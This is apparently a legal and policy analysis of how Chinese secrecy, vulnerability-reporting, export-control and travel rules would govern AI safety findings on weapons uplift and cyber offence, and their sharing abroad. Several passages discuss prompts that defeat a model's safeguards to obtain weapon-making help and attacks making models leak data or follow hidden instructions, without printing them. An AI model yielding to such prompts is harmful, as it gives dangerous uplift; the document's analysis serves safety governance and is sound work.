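This is the strongest civilian case for designation. The funding ministry asks about secrecy when the project starts and again when it ends, so the finding will probably reach someone with the power to designate it. Officials would have good grounds to classify the stand-in task, the marking scheme and the scores for each stage, because these are unpublished data in a sensitive field and the laboratory can control who sees them. They would also have good grounds to classify the instructions the model wrote. It would be harder to justify classifying the conclusion that the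 model gives substantial help, which the laboratory could put in a separate document.

It also matters who owns the model. The records of the trial stay in China if the developer is Chinese, but if it is American, every prompt and answer passes through the company's servers. The company may therefore hold the dangerous output before anyone in China has considered classifying it. Officials could still protect the scores and the marking scheme, which the developer never sees. But a laboratory whose test questions were already secret could not lawfully use the foreign service, because sending scientific secrets over the internet is banned.

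### A company tests an unreleased model

The Hangzhou company in the earlier example, whose testers found that its model gave real help with one step in making a weapon, is in a similar legal position. Nobody outside the company has the model, so nobody outside can repeat the test, and neither the exclusion for public information nor the one for knowledge that is hard to control applies. Officials would have good grounds to classify the output, the materials and any detailed scores, and an arguable case for classifying the conclusion. The practical difference is that they will probably hear of the finding only if the company tells them.

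Findings about help with weapons are likely to become routine. DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the policy sorts unreleased models into three tiers and covers four areas of risk, including chemical and biological risk. Before publishing any model's weights, DeepSeek will test the model in all four areas without the filters that protect its online service.

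The lowest tier, L1, covers models that are weaker in the area concerned than the best open-weight model. L2 models match or surpass the best open-weight model but not the leading closed models, and L3 models match or surpass both. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will release the weights of an L3 model only if its assessment shows that the remaining risk is far enough from the red line, and that it will record the assessment internally.

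DeepSeek's policy already lets the company publish its conclusions without all the evidence behind them. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the document accompanying each release must describe the risks that DeepSeek evaluated and explain why it published the model, but the company has not promised to publish its full safety analysis for the most capable models. A secrecy official could accept a similar arrangement. None of the accounts of the policy mentions state secrecy, and the company's own ethics committee grants the approvals.

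Designation could also be temporary. If officials cannot fix a period in advance, Article 32 of the 2025 Designation Provisions allows a secret to end when a specific condition is met. For a fault that the developer can repair, they could keep the finding secret until the company had retrained the model and confirmed that it no longer gave the dangerous help.

If the company releases the weights without fixing the model, the case for secrecy quickly weakens because outsiders can discover the ability themselves. Article 21 of the 2015 Provisions requires early declassification of a secret that has spread beyond remedy. Officials who thought a finding serious enough to classify would therefore have a strong reason to oppose the release, although designating the finding does not by itself block it.

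### A test that anyone can repeat

Once a model's weights are public, any competent laboratory anywhere can test it. If the test uses public questions, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's did, others can reproduce the scores in a few days. Such knowledge is clearly hard to control, so officials would have weak grounds for classifying either the conclusion or the scores.

Officials would have a better case for designating a finding if the test were private, because someone without the questions might get a different result. On DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 model was level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used some non-public benchmarks and found it level with one released about eight months earlier. Those figures concern general ability, not weapons, but they show that testers with access to the same model can get different results.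 Private test materials could therefore be secret even though the model is public.

Anyone can get an open-weight model to write weapons instructions, but most people cannot tell whether the instructions would work. A copy in which experts have marked the mistakes is more useful to an attacker than anything the model produces alone. Officials would therefore have good grounds to classify the experts' corrections, but much weaker grounds to classify the unmarked text.

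This case depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their strongest models. In Shen (2026), Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, suggests that China may decide such models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form. If developers kept the weights private, a finding about help with weapons would be much easier to classify.

### A result already published abroad

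Suppose a British institute publishes an uplift trial showing that a widely used model helps novices with biological work, and a Chinese laboratory runs the same trial and gets the same result. The exclusion for public information would then keep the shared conclusion and the published scores from being designated secret, even if the Chinese laboratory got its result first and had not yet disclosed it.

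Officials could still classify new details, such as results from a harder task or a different model. Public knowledge that an American model gives dangerous help does not reveal whether a Chinese model does too, although foreign readers might guess that it does if the two are similarly capable.

A finding may also be published abroad after China has designated it. Its spread should then lead to early declassification, but Article 21 leaves that decision to the body that designated it or that body's superior. A laboratory would be taking a risk if it treated its own copy as open as soon as the foreign paper appeared.

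### Work inside a classified defence project

If the armed forces commissioned a classified study of whether a model could help an enemy make a chemical weapon, all four parts of the finding would almost certainly be secret by derivative designation. Even the conclusion alone would reveal what the armed forces had tested and what worried them.

If defence rules govern the study, the laboratory cannot rely on the exclusions in the 2015 Provisions, although another laboratory could if it ran the same test on the same model in a civilian project.

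An accidental discovery that does not draw on the secret task is the main exception and would need its own designation. The laboratory could not publish it freely in the meantime, because civilian rules require a secrecy review of papers from classified projects, and defence rules are unlikely to be looser.

The table rates the legal grounds for classifying each part of a finding in the five cases. The ratings are inferences from the rules, because no known decision has tested them.

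| Case | Conclusion | Scores | Method and materials | Dangerous output | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory, closed model | Arguable | Strong if detailed | Strong if unpublished | Strong, but weaker if a foreign developer already holds it | Who owns the model |
| Company, unreleased model | Arguable | Strong if detailed | Strong if unpublished | Strong | Whether the company reports the finding, and whether it releases the model |
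| Open-weight model | Weak | Weak for public tests, arguable for private ones | Strong if unpublished and hazardous | Weak for raw text, strong for expert corrections | Whether outsiders can get the same result |
| Result already published abroad | None for the published conclusion | None for published scores, arguable for new ones | Strong only for new, hazardous material | Strong only for new output | How much the Chinese test adds |
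| Classified defence project | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Whether the finding draws on the secret task |

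## Findings about cyber offence

A test of whether a model can help with weapons produces information about the model, but a cyber test can also produce information about other people's software. A model searching real programs for weaknesses may find one that nobody knew about. If it does, rules on software vulnerabilities apply alongside the secrecy system, whether or not anyone has classified the finding.

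| What the test produces | Example | Rules most likely to restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| A measure of the model's skill | The share of practice networks that the model broke into | Secrecy rules, if a body designates the result |
| A technique or tool | Software that lets the model search programs for flaws unaided | Secrecy rules, export controls and a ban on publishing attack tools |
| An unknown flaw in real software | A mistake in a mail server that lets outsiders read messages | Rules on software flaws, and secrecy rules in some cases |

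If a model breaks into a practice network through a previously unknown flaw in real mail server software, that one test gives the testers a success rate, a method that worked, and knowledge of a flaw that endangers every organisation using the software.

### Who must report a flaw, and how fast

China's main rules on software flaws are the Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products (网络产品安全漏洞管理规定, "the 2021 vulnerability rules"). The industry ministry, the cyberspace regulator and the police ministry issued them on 12 July 2021, and they took effect that September, according to Mok's *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021). The cyberspace regulator coordinates the system, according to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021). The industry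 ministry manages it, and the police pursue people who exploit flaws to commit crimes.

The rules cover hardware and software providers, network operators, and anyone who finds, collects or publishes flaws. Providers have the strictest duty. Under Article 7, a provider that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it within two days to a platform run by the industry ministry. The report describes the affected product and version, the flaw's technical features, and how much harm it could do. The provider must also repair the flaw and tell affected users about the risk and the remedy. If the flaw is in a component made by another company, the provider must notify that company immediately.

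The two-day deadline does not apply to someone who finds a flaw in somebody else's product. HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a summary by an American company that runs flaw-reporting programmes, notes that Article 6 encourages outsiders to tell the product's provider. Article 10 encourages them to report to the industry ministry and other state databases. So the two-day rule would apply to the Hangzhou developer if its model found a flaw in the developer's own chat application, but not if the model found one in a foreign mail server.

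The authorities may expect more than the text requires. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool that software around the world uses to keep records. Article 6 encourages such reports to the maker. The next month, Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its information-sharing platform, because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. The case does not establish that every finder must report. Alibaba Cloud may also have counted as a provider, since its own products could have contained Log4j, and the suspension concerned its role as a partner. Even so, a company whose model finds a serious flaw would be unwise to tell only the foreign maker.

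### What may be published or sent abroad

Article 9 bars people who find or collect flaws from publishing one before the provider has a remedy. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess the matter with the provider and report to the industry and police ministries, which decide. It also bars them from publishing programs made specifically to exploit flaws, or details of flaws in systems that operators are using. When they publish a flaw, it requires them to publish the repair or precaution at the same time. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* called the limit on early publication controversial, although many security researchers elsewhere also wait for a repair before they publish.

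The more unusual restriction is on private sharing. Article 9 forbids giving undisclosed information about a flaw to any foreign organisation or individual other than the product's provider. A Chinese laboratory whose model finds a flaw in an American operating system may therefore tell the American company that makes it, but not a British testing institute or a rival foreign AI developer that wants to check whether its own model can find the same flaw. This restriction applies without any designation, catalogue or secrecy level.

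A cautious laboratory would assume that the restriction covers private warnings. It uses the word "provide" (提供), where most of the other restrictions in Article 9 use "publish" (发布), and it would achieve little if anyone could avoid it by sending a private email. A lawyer could still argue that the whole article binds only people who release flaws to the public through online platforms, media, conferences or competitions, because its opening words refer to them.

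Warnings about the model itself are easier to share under these rules. A statement that a model found several unknown flaws in common office software names no product and gives no technical detail, so it is hard to call information about a flaw. A success rate on practice networks is even further from what the rules cover. Until the providers have fixed the flaws, however, the laboratory has to leave out the examples that would convince a sceptical foreign reader.

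A prompt that gets past a model's refusals is harder to classify. A model that writes attack code when asked is not faulty in the ordinary sense, since it is doing what its developer built it to do. But if the developer added safeguards and a prompt defeats them, the prompt exposes a weakness in a software product. Treating that weakness as a flaw would have odd results for sharing the prompt abroad. A Chinese developer could share it with a foreign developer if it also worked on the foreign developer's model, because the foreign developer would then be the provider of an affected product. It could not share a prompt that worked only on its own model, because the foreign developer would not be a provider.

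### Flaws that may also be state secrets

The 2021 vulnerability rules do not specify what to do when a flaw may also be a state secret, and they are hard to reconcile with the secrecy rules. A provider has two days to report a flaw, whereas the secrecy procedure for unclear matters allows 10 working days just to submit a proposal. Providers normally report through an online platform, but the 2015 Provisions forbid sending scientific secrets over the internet. A provider with a very sensitive flaw could ask the industry ministry for an offline way to report, which would satisfy both sets of rules, though neither describes one.

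If officials designate a flaw as a state secret, the rules' permission to tell a foreign provider about it probably would not apply. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of an early draft shows that the industry ministry intended the rules to be a normative document, which ranks below laws and administrative regulations. The State Secrets Law would therefore prevail, and the laboratory would need approval before telling the provider that its product was unsafe.

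A provider has a good argument against classifying a flaw in its own product. Officials may not classify matters that state rules require to be public, and Article 7 requires the provider to tell affected users about the risk. For a product with millions of users, telling users is nearly the same as telling the public. The argument does not help someone who finds a flaw in another company's product, because that person has no users to tell.

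### Whether AI has changed the rules

The 2021 vulnerability rules have no known amendments, but the legislature amended the law behind them, the Cybersecurity Law, on 28 October 2025, according to JETRO's Japanese translation. The amendment changed the law's article numbers. The vulnerability rules cite its penalty provisions by their old numbers, so readers now have to match each reference to the current text.

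In 2026 the authorities began building institutions for flaws in AI products:

- In July, an alliance formed to standardise how its members find, report, disclose and share AI security flaws, according to ITBear's *启明星辰成人工智能安全漏洞治理联盟首批成员 共筑AI安全生态* (2026).
- In August, the industry ministry promised to build and make good use of a database of flaws in AI products, as 封面新闻's *工信部：建好用好人工智能产品安全漏洞库* (2026) reported from a government press conference.
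- In September, a national database of AI security flaws named the first companies to give it technical support. One was the security company Venustech, which announced its selection in *启明星辰入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库首批技术支撑单位* (2026).

It is unclear whether the August and September announcements concern the same database. Both mainly cover flaws in AI products, whereas a cyber test may find flaws in ordinary software. No known 2026 guidance treats a flaw differently because a model found it, so the 2021 duties presumably apply as if a person had found it.

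Those duties are suited to flaws that arrive slowly, but a model could find hundreds in a week across products from dozens of companies. The laboratory would have to identify every provider, check every flaw and keep each one confidential until its provider had a remedy. The ban on telling other foreigners would make this harder, because the laboratory could not openly ask foreign specialists for help. Chinese authorities could help by letting trusted foreign coordinators receive reports on behalf of many providers, but the present text makes no exception for them.

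### Where reported flaws go

The official purpose of the system is to get flaws repaired. In Mok's summary, the duties on providers are meant to ensure that they patch flaws promptly, publish them reasonably and help users take precautions. Officials still describe the system this way. 第一财经's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026) reported that on 10 November 2026 a first group of 18 collection platforms, including the industry ministry's, signed a self-discipline convention. It covers how they register, manage users and handle each flaw from collection to publication. The announcement described the platforms as a link between researchers and product providers that helps them find and deal with risks together.

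Foreign analysts suspect that the system also supplies China's hackers with software flaws. Under Article 7, each report goes to the industry ministry, the police ministry's notification centre and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that CNCERT shared flaws with technical partners that included a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Intelligence officers could therefore learn of a flaw while it was still open to attack.

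In its *Digital Defense Report* (2022), Microsoft observed that Chinese groups used more previously unknown flaws in the year after the rules took effect, and judged that the reporting duty had probably contributed. But the groups could also have become better at finding flaws themselves, and outsiders can count only detected attacks. In 2017, the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future found that a separate Chinese national database, linked to the Ministry of State Security, usually published flaws faster than its American counterpart but was slow with some that Chinese hackers were exploiting.

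The evidence that reported flaws have a route to the intelligence service is fairly strong, because it comes from the text of the rules and the partners' public records. Evidence that the service uses those flaws is circumstantial, and no known public case traces a particular flaw from a compulsory report to a Chinese attack. Other governments also collect flaws, and the United States has a formal process for deciding which ones its agencies may keep secret. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours for a first warning, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. China's rule also covers flaws that nobody has used yet, which are the most valuable to an intelligence service.

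China's system for reporting security flaws matters for AI findings because a powerful model could greatly increase the number of flaws found. The system also gives the state a reason to leave some flaws unclassified, since it already brings flaws in Chinese products to officials within two days, without the paperwork and access limits of a state secret. But a flaw that an agency had chosen to use in its own operations would almost certainly be secret under the fields for defence or state security.

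### Why cyber skill is closer to defence

Most of the five premises for designating a weapons finding also apply to a cyber finding, but the premise about harm is easier to satisfy. This is because leaking a cyber finding can often weaken "national defence and public security capability" even if that phrase covers only the state's own forces and equipment.

Armed forces, police and intelligence services can use a model that finds software flaws or breaks into networks. A detailed score for a leading Chinese model may therefore suggest what tools the Chinese state has, and weak scores on defensive tasks may suggest where its networks are exposed. A flaw in software that ministries or power stations run is a more direct risk, because it exposes state equipment to attack. Findings about biology reveal less about the state's capabilities, because China has joined the treaty that bans biological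 weapons, and a model's skill at making them should not reflect anything its forces lawfully do.

On 13 September 2026 the journal of China's cyberspace regulator published an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports Chen's view that the two models marked a point at which AI was making it much more efficient to find flaws and develop malware, and easier to turn this work into weapons. Chen saw this as a serious risk to China's critical information infrastructure and listed a disruptive change in cyber offence and defence second among six AI risks. The article gave no example of an attack.

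Chen's view has support elsewhere in the government. Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the cyberspace regulator, told a forum the same week that AI-driven attacks had become a key variable in national cybersecurity, according to Economic Daily's *人工智能重塑网络安全治理格局* (2026). Chen also called AI the main arena of global technological competition, according to the translation in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. An official who shared that view could argue that detailed scores reveal China's competitive position as well as its defences.

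These statements make it hard for a laboratory to claim that it did not know a cyber finding bore on national security, but they do not make such findings secret. Chen's article could even support disclosure, because in it a minister responsible for counter-espionage publicly discussed what two models could do and why it mattered, the kind of main conclusion a safety team would want to share. However, those models were American, and their makers had already publicised them. No comparable official article about the offensive skill of a named Chinese model is known.

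### Why a flaw in foreign software is hard to contain

Suppose a Chinese laboratory's model finds a flaw in a foreign web browser used worldwide. Others may find the same flaw even if the laboratory keeps it secret, because anyone can obtain the browser and search it, and other developers' models may be about as good at searching. This weakens the case for secrecy, which is that a leak would let attackers strike before the browser's maker could respond.

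AI strengthens the argument that Article 11 of the 2015 Provisions, which exempts knowledge that is hard to control, covers the flaw. A discoverer could hope to be the only one who knew about a flaw for a long time when finding it took a rare expert several months, but if a widely available model can find it in an afternoon, it may stay secret only until someone else asks the model to look.

Keeping the flaw secret would also leave Chinese users exposed. Chinese companies and offices run foreign software too, and normally only the maker can fix it for everyone. Officials could protect selected Chinese networks by quietly changing their settings, but the secret would become harder to keep as they warned more networks. Once the maker issues a fix, specialists can compare the old and new versions to work out what the flaw was, so designating it secret would then protect little.

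An intelligence service may draw the opposite conclusion from these arguments. If a flaw will soon become known, the service has reason to use it quickly, and an operation may need only a short period of secrecy. Officials could set the designation to end when the maker releases a patch. The exclusion in Article 11 might not prevent the designation, because it applies only to science and technology, and an agency could designate the flaw as a state security matter instead.

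### Techniques and the draft export catalogue

China may soon control exports of cyber techniques and tools without having to classify them as secret. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published draft additions to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, including 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The official notice from 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry, proposes to exempt technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. The notice took comments until 15 November and requires exporters to register transfers, licences and certain changes of ownership until the final catalogue takes effect. The ministry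 proposed the controls because such tools could be used to attack sensitive systems and bypass national defences, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). A success rate or a warning alone is not a technology in this sense, and the ministry's spokesperson said that products made with the listed technologies would fall outside the controls. The draft would make it harder for a foreign laboratory to obtain the Chinese testers' flaw-finding software unless it was already public. Open-source release of a restricted technology would qualify for automatic licensing, so a developer could find it easier to publish a tool than to license it to one foreign partner.

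### What Chinese institutions publish

Chinese institutions already publish a good deal about AI and cybersecurity. In September 2025 CNCERT announced the results of a public test in which outside security researchers found 281 flaws in 15 Chinese AI products. Of these, 177 were specific to large AI models, such as ways to make a model leak information or follow a hidden instruction. The organisers named some of the products that had done well. The test shows that a state body can publicise weaknesses in Chinese AI products, but it measured how well the products resist attacks, not how well the models carry them out.

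Measures of offensive skill are also public, though usually labelled as defensive. In October 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, announced the first results of an assessment of AI agents that find software flaws. 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) reported that a system from the Chinese security company 360 was the first to pass. The assessment's 12 requirements covered the range of targets, task complexity, degree of automation and accuracy of the discoveries. A few days later the World Internet Conference, an annual event in China, selected the same system as a model case for finding flaws at scale in software used worldwide, according to 环球网's *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例* (2026).

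A pass mark for a commercial product is quite different from a finding that a general model can break into company networks, and 360 gains customers from the publicity. Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports are closer to such a finding, because the lab tests general models for dangerous cyber-offence capabilities and publishes the results. Chinese academic journals also publish reviews of how large models are changing attack and defence.

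A model's cyber skill is also hard to keep secret once its developer releases the model. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) covered the draft export controls together with the downloadable release of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. As with weapons tests, classifying a general score that foreign testers can reproduce would hide little. Officials would have much better grounds to classify a detailed result for an unreleased model that outperformed every public one, particularly if the test used copies of real Chinese networks. No Chinese institution is known to have published such a result.

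## What designation would mean for sharing a finding abroad

If officials classify a finding, the state, rather than the laboratory, decides who abroad can be told about it. The state may still share the finding under China's legal procedure for giving state secrets to foreign recipients, or officials may declassify it so that the laboratory can seek to publish it. Neither route guarantees the laboratory an answer by a particular date.

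### Who approves a transfer

Under Article 32 of the 2015 Provisions, providing a scientific secret in exchanges or cooperation with foreign parties requires official approval and a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. The approving body depends on the level of secrecy.

| Level | Starting position | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Top secret | In principle not provided abroad, unless truly necessary | The science ministry, after the central department in charge has agreed |
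| Secret | May be provided with approval | The central department in charge |
| Confidential | May be provided with approval | The central department in charge, or its counterpart in the provincial government |

After approving a transfer, a department has 10 working days to file it with the science department at its own level of government, so the filing does not delay the transfer. Article 32 sets no deadline for the approval itself, no criteria for granting it and no faster procedure for emergencies. By contrast, under Article 61 of the Implementing Regulations, a unit must report an actual or possible leak within 24 hours.

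Provincial organs can classify a finding at any level, but provincial departments can approve transfers abroad only at the confidential level, and city organs cannot approve any transfers. If an official in Zhejiang cautiously classifies a finding as secret rather than confidential, every later request to share it abroad must go to Beijing. A company that expects to warn foreign developers therefore has good reason to argue for the confidential level at the start.

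The company may also struggle to find the right department. A finding about weapons could interest the health or police authorities as well as the ministries that deal with AI. Article 32 refers only to the "relevant" department in charge and has no procedure for disagreements between departments. If no catalogue lists the finding, the company may already have spent up to 20 working days learning whether the finding is secret.

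### What the 2024 law changed

When the science ministry wrote Article 32, the State Secrets Law contained the basic approval procedure, but it no longer does. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* shows the old and new texts side by side.

| | Article 30 of the 2010 law | Article 37 of the 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Foreign parties in contacts and cooperation | Recipients abroad, and organisations that foreign parties have set up in China |
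| Foreign employees who need a secret for their work | Covered | Covered |
| Approval | A relevant department of the State Council or a provincial government | As relevant state rules provide |
| Confidentiality agreement | Required | Not mentioned |

Article 37 is of little use without the other rules it refers to. For scientific secrets, Article 32 of the 2015 Provisions is almost certainly one of them. There could be newer rules that outsiders have not seen, and they could name different approving bodies.

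Article 44 of the Implementing Regulations restores the confidentiality agreement and also requires the organ or unit to review and assess the transfer and to press the recipient to meet the secrecy requirements. The article does not name an approving body or set a deadline. Pressing the recipient could be awkward, since a Chinese company can ask a foreign partner how it stores a document but can hardly inspect a foreign government's testing institute. A transfer that Chinese officials have agreed to could still fail because the recipient rejects the terms.

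The reference to foreign-established organisations means that a Chinese tester cannot avoid the approval procedure by handing the report to a foreign developer's office in Beijing. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a foreign-owned company registered in China, which is legally a Chinese company. This may not matter much for scientific results, because Article 35 of the 2015 Provisions requires Article 32 approval before anyone uses a secret result in cooperation with foreign-invested or foreign companies inside China. The same article requires approval for exporting a secret result. A transfer to a purely Chinese recipient needs only a confidentiality agreement and the consent of the body that designated the secret.

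### Effects on ordinary scientific exchange

Article 30 of the 2015 Provisions bars scientific secrets from public lectures, study visits and joint research, from published papers, broadcasts and websites, and from public exhibitions. Because the article specifies "public" (公开) joint research, a closed project with a foreign partner may still be possible if the laboratory has Article 32 approval. Article 31 bars people from sharing scientific secrets in private contacts and correspondence, so a tester may not informally warn a friend at a foreign laboratory.

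Even for an approved transfer, Article 28 of the State Secrets Law restricts how the material can leave China. Nobody may post or ship a document or drive containing state secrets out of the country, and carrying one across the border requires approval. Article 29 of the Implementing Regulations bans taking top secret material out of the country unless other state rules allow it.

The rules on sending state secrets electronically are inconsistent. The 2010 law banned sending them over the internet outright, and the 2015 Provisions still do. Article 29 of the 2024 law bans it only without effective protection that meets state standards. A company could argue that the newer, higher-ranking law now permits a properly encrypted transfer, but a stricter ministerial rule does not necessarily conflict with a more permissive law, so asking a ministry to send the material would be safer.

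Article 29 of the 2015 Provisions requires staff with access to scientific secrets to go through a secrecy review before they publish papers, apply for patents or take part in academic exchanges. They must also tell their secrecy office before joining foreign scientific or business activities. The article does not limit these duties to the classified subject, so a tester with one secret finding may need clearance for an unrelated paper. Under Article 42 of the Implementing Regulations, organs and units check material item by item before releasing it.

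Designation would be especially disruptive for international teams. Article 34 of the 2015 Provisions allows a classified project to employ foreign staff only in exceptional cases and with approval, while Article 44 of the Implementing Regulations treats a foreign employee who needs access to a secret much like a foreign recipient. Neither article covers a foreign employee who made the discovery. If one of the Hangzhou company's testers were Singaporean, she would know the result before anyone had classified it. The company would presumably have to seek approval for her to continue or move her to other work, and it would want a written promise of secrecy in either case.

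The patent rules matter more for a remedy than for a warning. Suppose the company invents a safeguard against the weakness it has found, and officials classify the safeguard too. If the safeguard is classified below top secret, Article 39 lets the company apply for a secret patent with the designating body's agreement. The company must have the safeguard declassified before it applies for an ordinary patent.

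State-funded laboratories may face restrictions on sharing data even when nobody has classified the finding. *Measures for the Management of Scientific Data*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes rules under which publicly funded scientific data should generally be shareable, with exceptions for classified information and for data going to foreign researchers. A university that wants to send raw test scores abroad would therefore have to check these rules as well as the secrecy system.

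### People who know secrets

A tester can carry a finding abroad without carrying a document, so Article 45 of the State Secrets Law requires people in classified posts (涉密人员) to get approval before leaving the country. The authorities must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. The law divides these people into core, important and ordinary groups according to how much secret material they handle.

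A tester at a private company does not hold a classified post when making a discovery, but may be given one afterwards. Article 28 of the 2015 Provisions requires each unit to determine which of its staff are involved with scientific secrets. Once the company identifies a tester as one of them, the tester would need approval even for a holiday abroad or a conference on an unrelated subject.

The procedure for approving travel abroad fits state institutions better than private companies. Under Article 52 of the Implementing Regulations, the personnel and secrecy offices give their opinions, and the decision then follows the employer's usual lines of authority for personnel and foreign affairs. A private developer may lack the lines of authority that a ministry's institute has. The traveller must also receive secrecy training before leaving and report on relevant matters while abroad.

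The restrictions continue after a person changes jobs. Article 46 of the State Secrets Law imposes a cooling-off period (脱密期) on people who leave classified posts, during which they may not take jobs or go abroad in breach of the rules. The 2010 version covered only employment, and the 2024 revision added travel, as NPC Observer's comparison shows. Neither the law nor the Implementing Regulations fix the length of the period, which the employer sets when the person leaves. The duty to keep the secret continues after the period ends, so a tester who then joined a foreign laboratory would still need official permission to tell the new employer about the finding.

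### Travel curbs outside the secrecy system

Some AI staff reportedly need permission to travel, though no report suggests they hold classified posts. In September 2026 Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that leading AI specialists at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek had needed approval to travel since earlier in the year. According to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the story, officials had since extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives whose work they considered important to national security. The measures did not ban all travel, and it was unclear whether they covered the families of all restricted specialists.

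The legal basis for these curbs is uncertain. They resemble the travel rules for classified posts, but Bloomberg's account does not connect them with any designation. Its sources said the aim was to stop technology, expertise and sensitive information from reaching the United States. That aim is broader than protecting particular secrets, so using a different system would make sense.

A separate regulation on leaving and entering China took effect on 15 September 2026. Premier Li Qiang signed it in July, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4 is the relevant part for AI staff. As translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), it lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken export control, technology trade or other rules in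 a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

Article 4 sets no maximum length for such a ban. It limits the other bans it creates to three years, including the ban for citizens who commit offences abroad that endanger national security and interests. Under Article 6, the authorities must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. But they need not tell the person anything if doing so could affect national security, so a researcher might learn of the ban only at the airport.

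The regulation creates no general requirement to seek approval before travelling, as 宋 and 管 of the law firm Han Kun note in *841 号令深度解读* (2026), but it does link technology export control to personal travel. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export control, reads the regulation more broadly. In *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), it considers that Article 4 gives a clear legal basis for exit bans on national security grounds even where nobody has broken a specific export law. CISTEC mentions reports that in March 2026, before the regulation existed, the authorities barred the chief executive of the AI company Manus from leaving China during a dispute over the company's sale to Meta.

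The wording supports Han Kun's narrower reading, since Article 4 requires a breach of some rule. But the phrase "and other rules" (等规定) is loose enough that officials could try to apply it to secrecy rules. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how China applies the rules only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). No known case involves someone who shared a safety finding.

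These curbs can hinder warnings even when no finding is secret. Safety teams share some of their most sensitive results at small, closed meetings, which a tester who cannot travel will miss. The tester could still discuss an unclassified finding with foreign colleagues on a video call, if no other law forbids it. If the finding were designated secret, that call would be illegal without approval.

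### Declassification

Officials can also release a finding by declassifying it. Article 20 of the State Secrets Law limits secrecy to 30 years for top secret matters, 20 for secret and 10 for confidential, unless other rules provide otherwise. Officials should choose a shorter period where possible. If they neither mark a secrecy period, declassification date or declassification condition nor give written notice of one, the maximum period for that level applies under Article 43 of the 2025 Designation Provisions.

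Even the shortest of these default periods is long for AI. A finding classified as confidential in December 2026 could stay secret until December 2036, when hardly anyone would still be using the model. Early declassification would therefore help a safety team much more than waiting for the period to end.

Article 42 of the 2025 Designation Provisions requires the designating body to review its secrets every year. It must declassify a secret early if the law or catalogue no longer covers it, if publication would do no harm, or if current rules require publication or the public needs to know. For scientific secrets, Article 21 of the 2015 Provisions adds another ground, that the information has already spread beyond remedy. A laboratory that did not designate the secret can propose declassification to the body that did, or to that body's superior, under Article 22 of the Implementing Regulations,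 but the article sets no time limit for a reply.

Once the developer has repaired the model and destroyed or secured the old version, the laboratory has a good argument for releasing the conclusion. The argument for releasing the test method is weaker, because the method could still work on other models.

Under Article 20 of the State Secrets Law, an official announcement counts as declassification when an organ or unit has kept something secret while deciding or handling a matter and then decides that its work requires publication. This would suit a ministry that kept a finding secret while preparing its response and then issued a public warning. It would not protect a company that published the finding on its own initiative, because the decision belongs to the body handling the matter. The provision fits the government's own deliberations better than a laboratory result, so it is uncertain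 how far officials could use it to declassify detailed test data.

The laboratory may need a separate decision to publish a finding even after it is declassified. Article 46 of the 2025 Designation Provisions requires declassified information to be reviewed again before publication, and if a different body produced the information, the body that originally classified it must consent.

### One urgent warning and four recipients

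Suppose the Hangzhou company discovers a short series of prompts that defeats its unreleased model's safeguards and obtains real help with one step in making a weapon. Its testers suspect that the prompts would also work on a popular foreign model. They think somebody else may discover them within weeks. The provincial secrecy department has designated the whole report as secret, so a central department must approve any transfer abroad. (The rules on software flaws might restrict the prompts as well.)

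A foreign government's AI institute may be the easiest recipient for Chinese officials to accept, because governments are used to protecting each other's confidential information. The central department could approve the transfer, or the Chinese government could take it over and deal with the other government directly. The confidentiality agreement would need to let the institute tell the foreign developer about the danger, since the developer is the company that could fix it. Chinese officials would have to assume that the foreign government's intelligence services might see the report, which is a reason to leave out the Chinese model's detailed scores.

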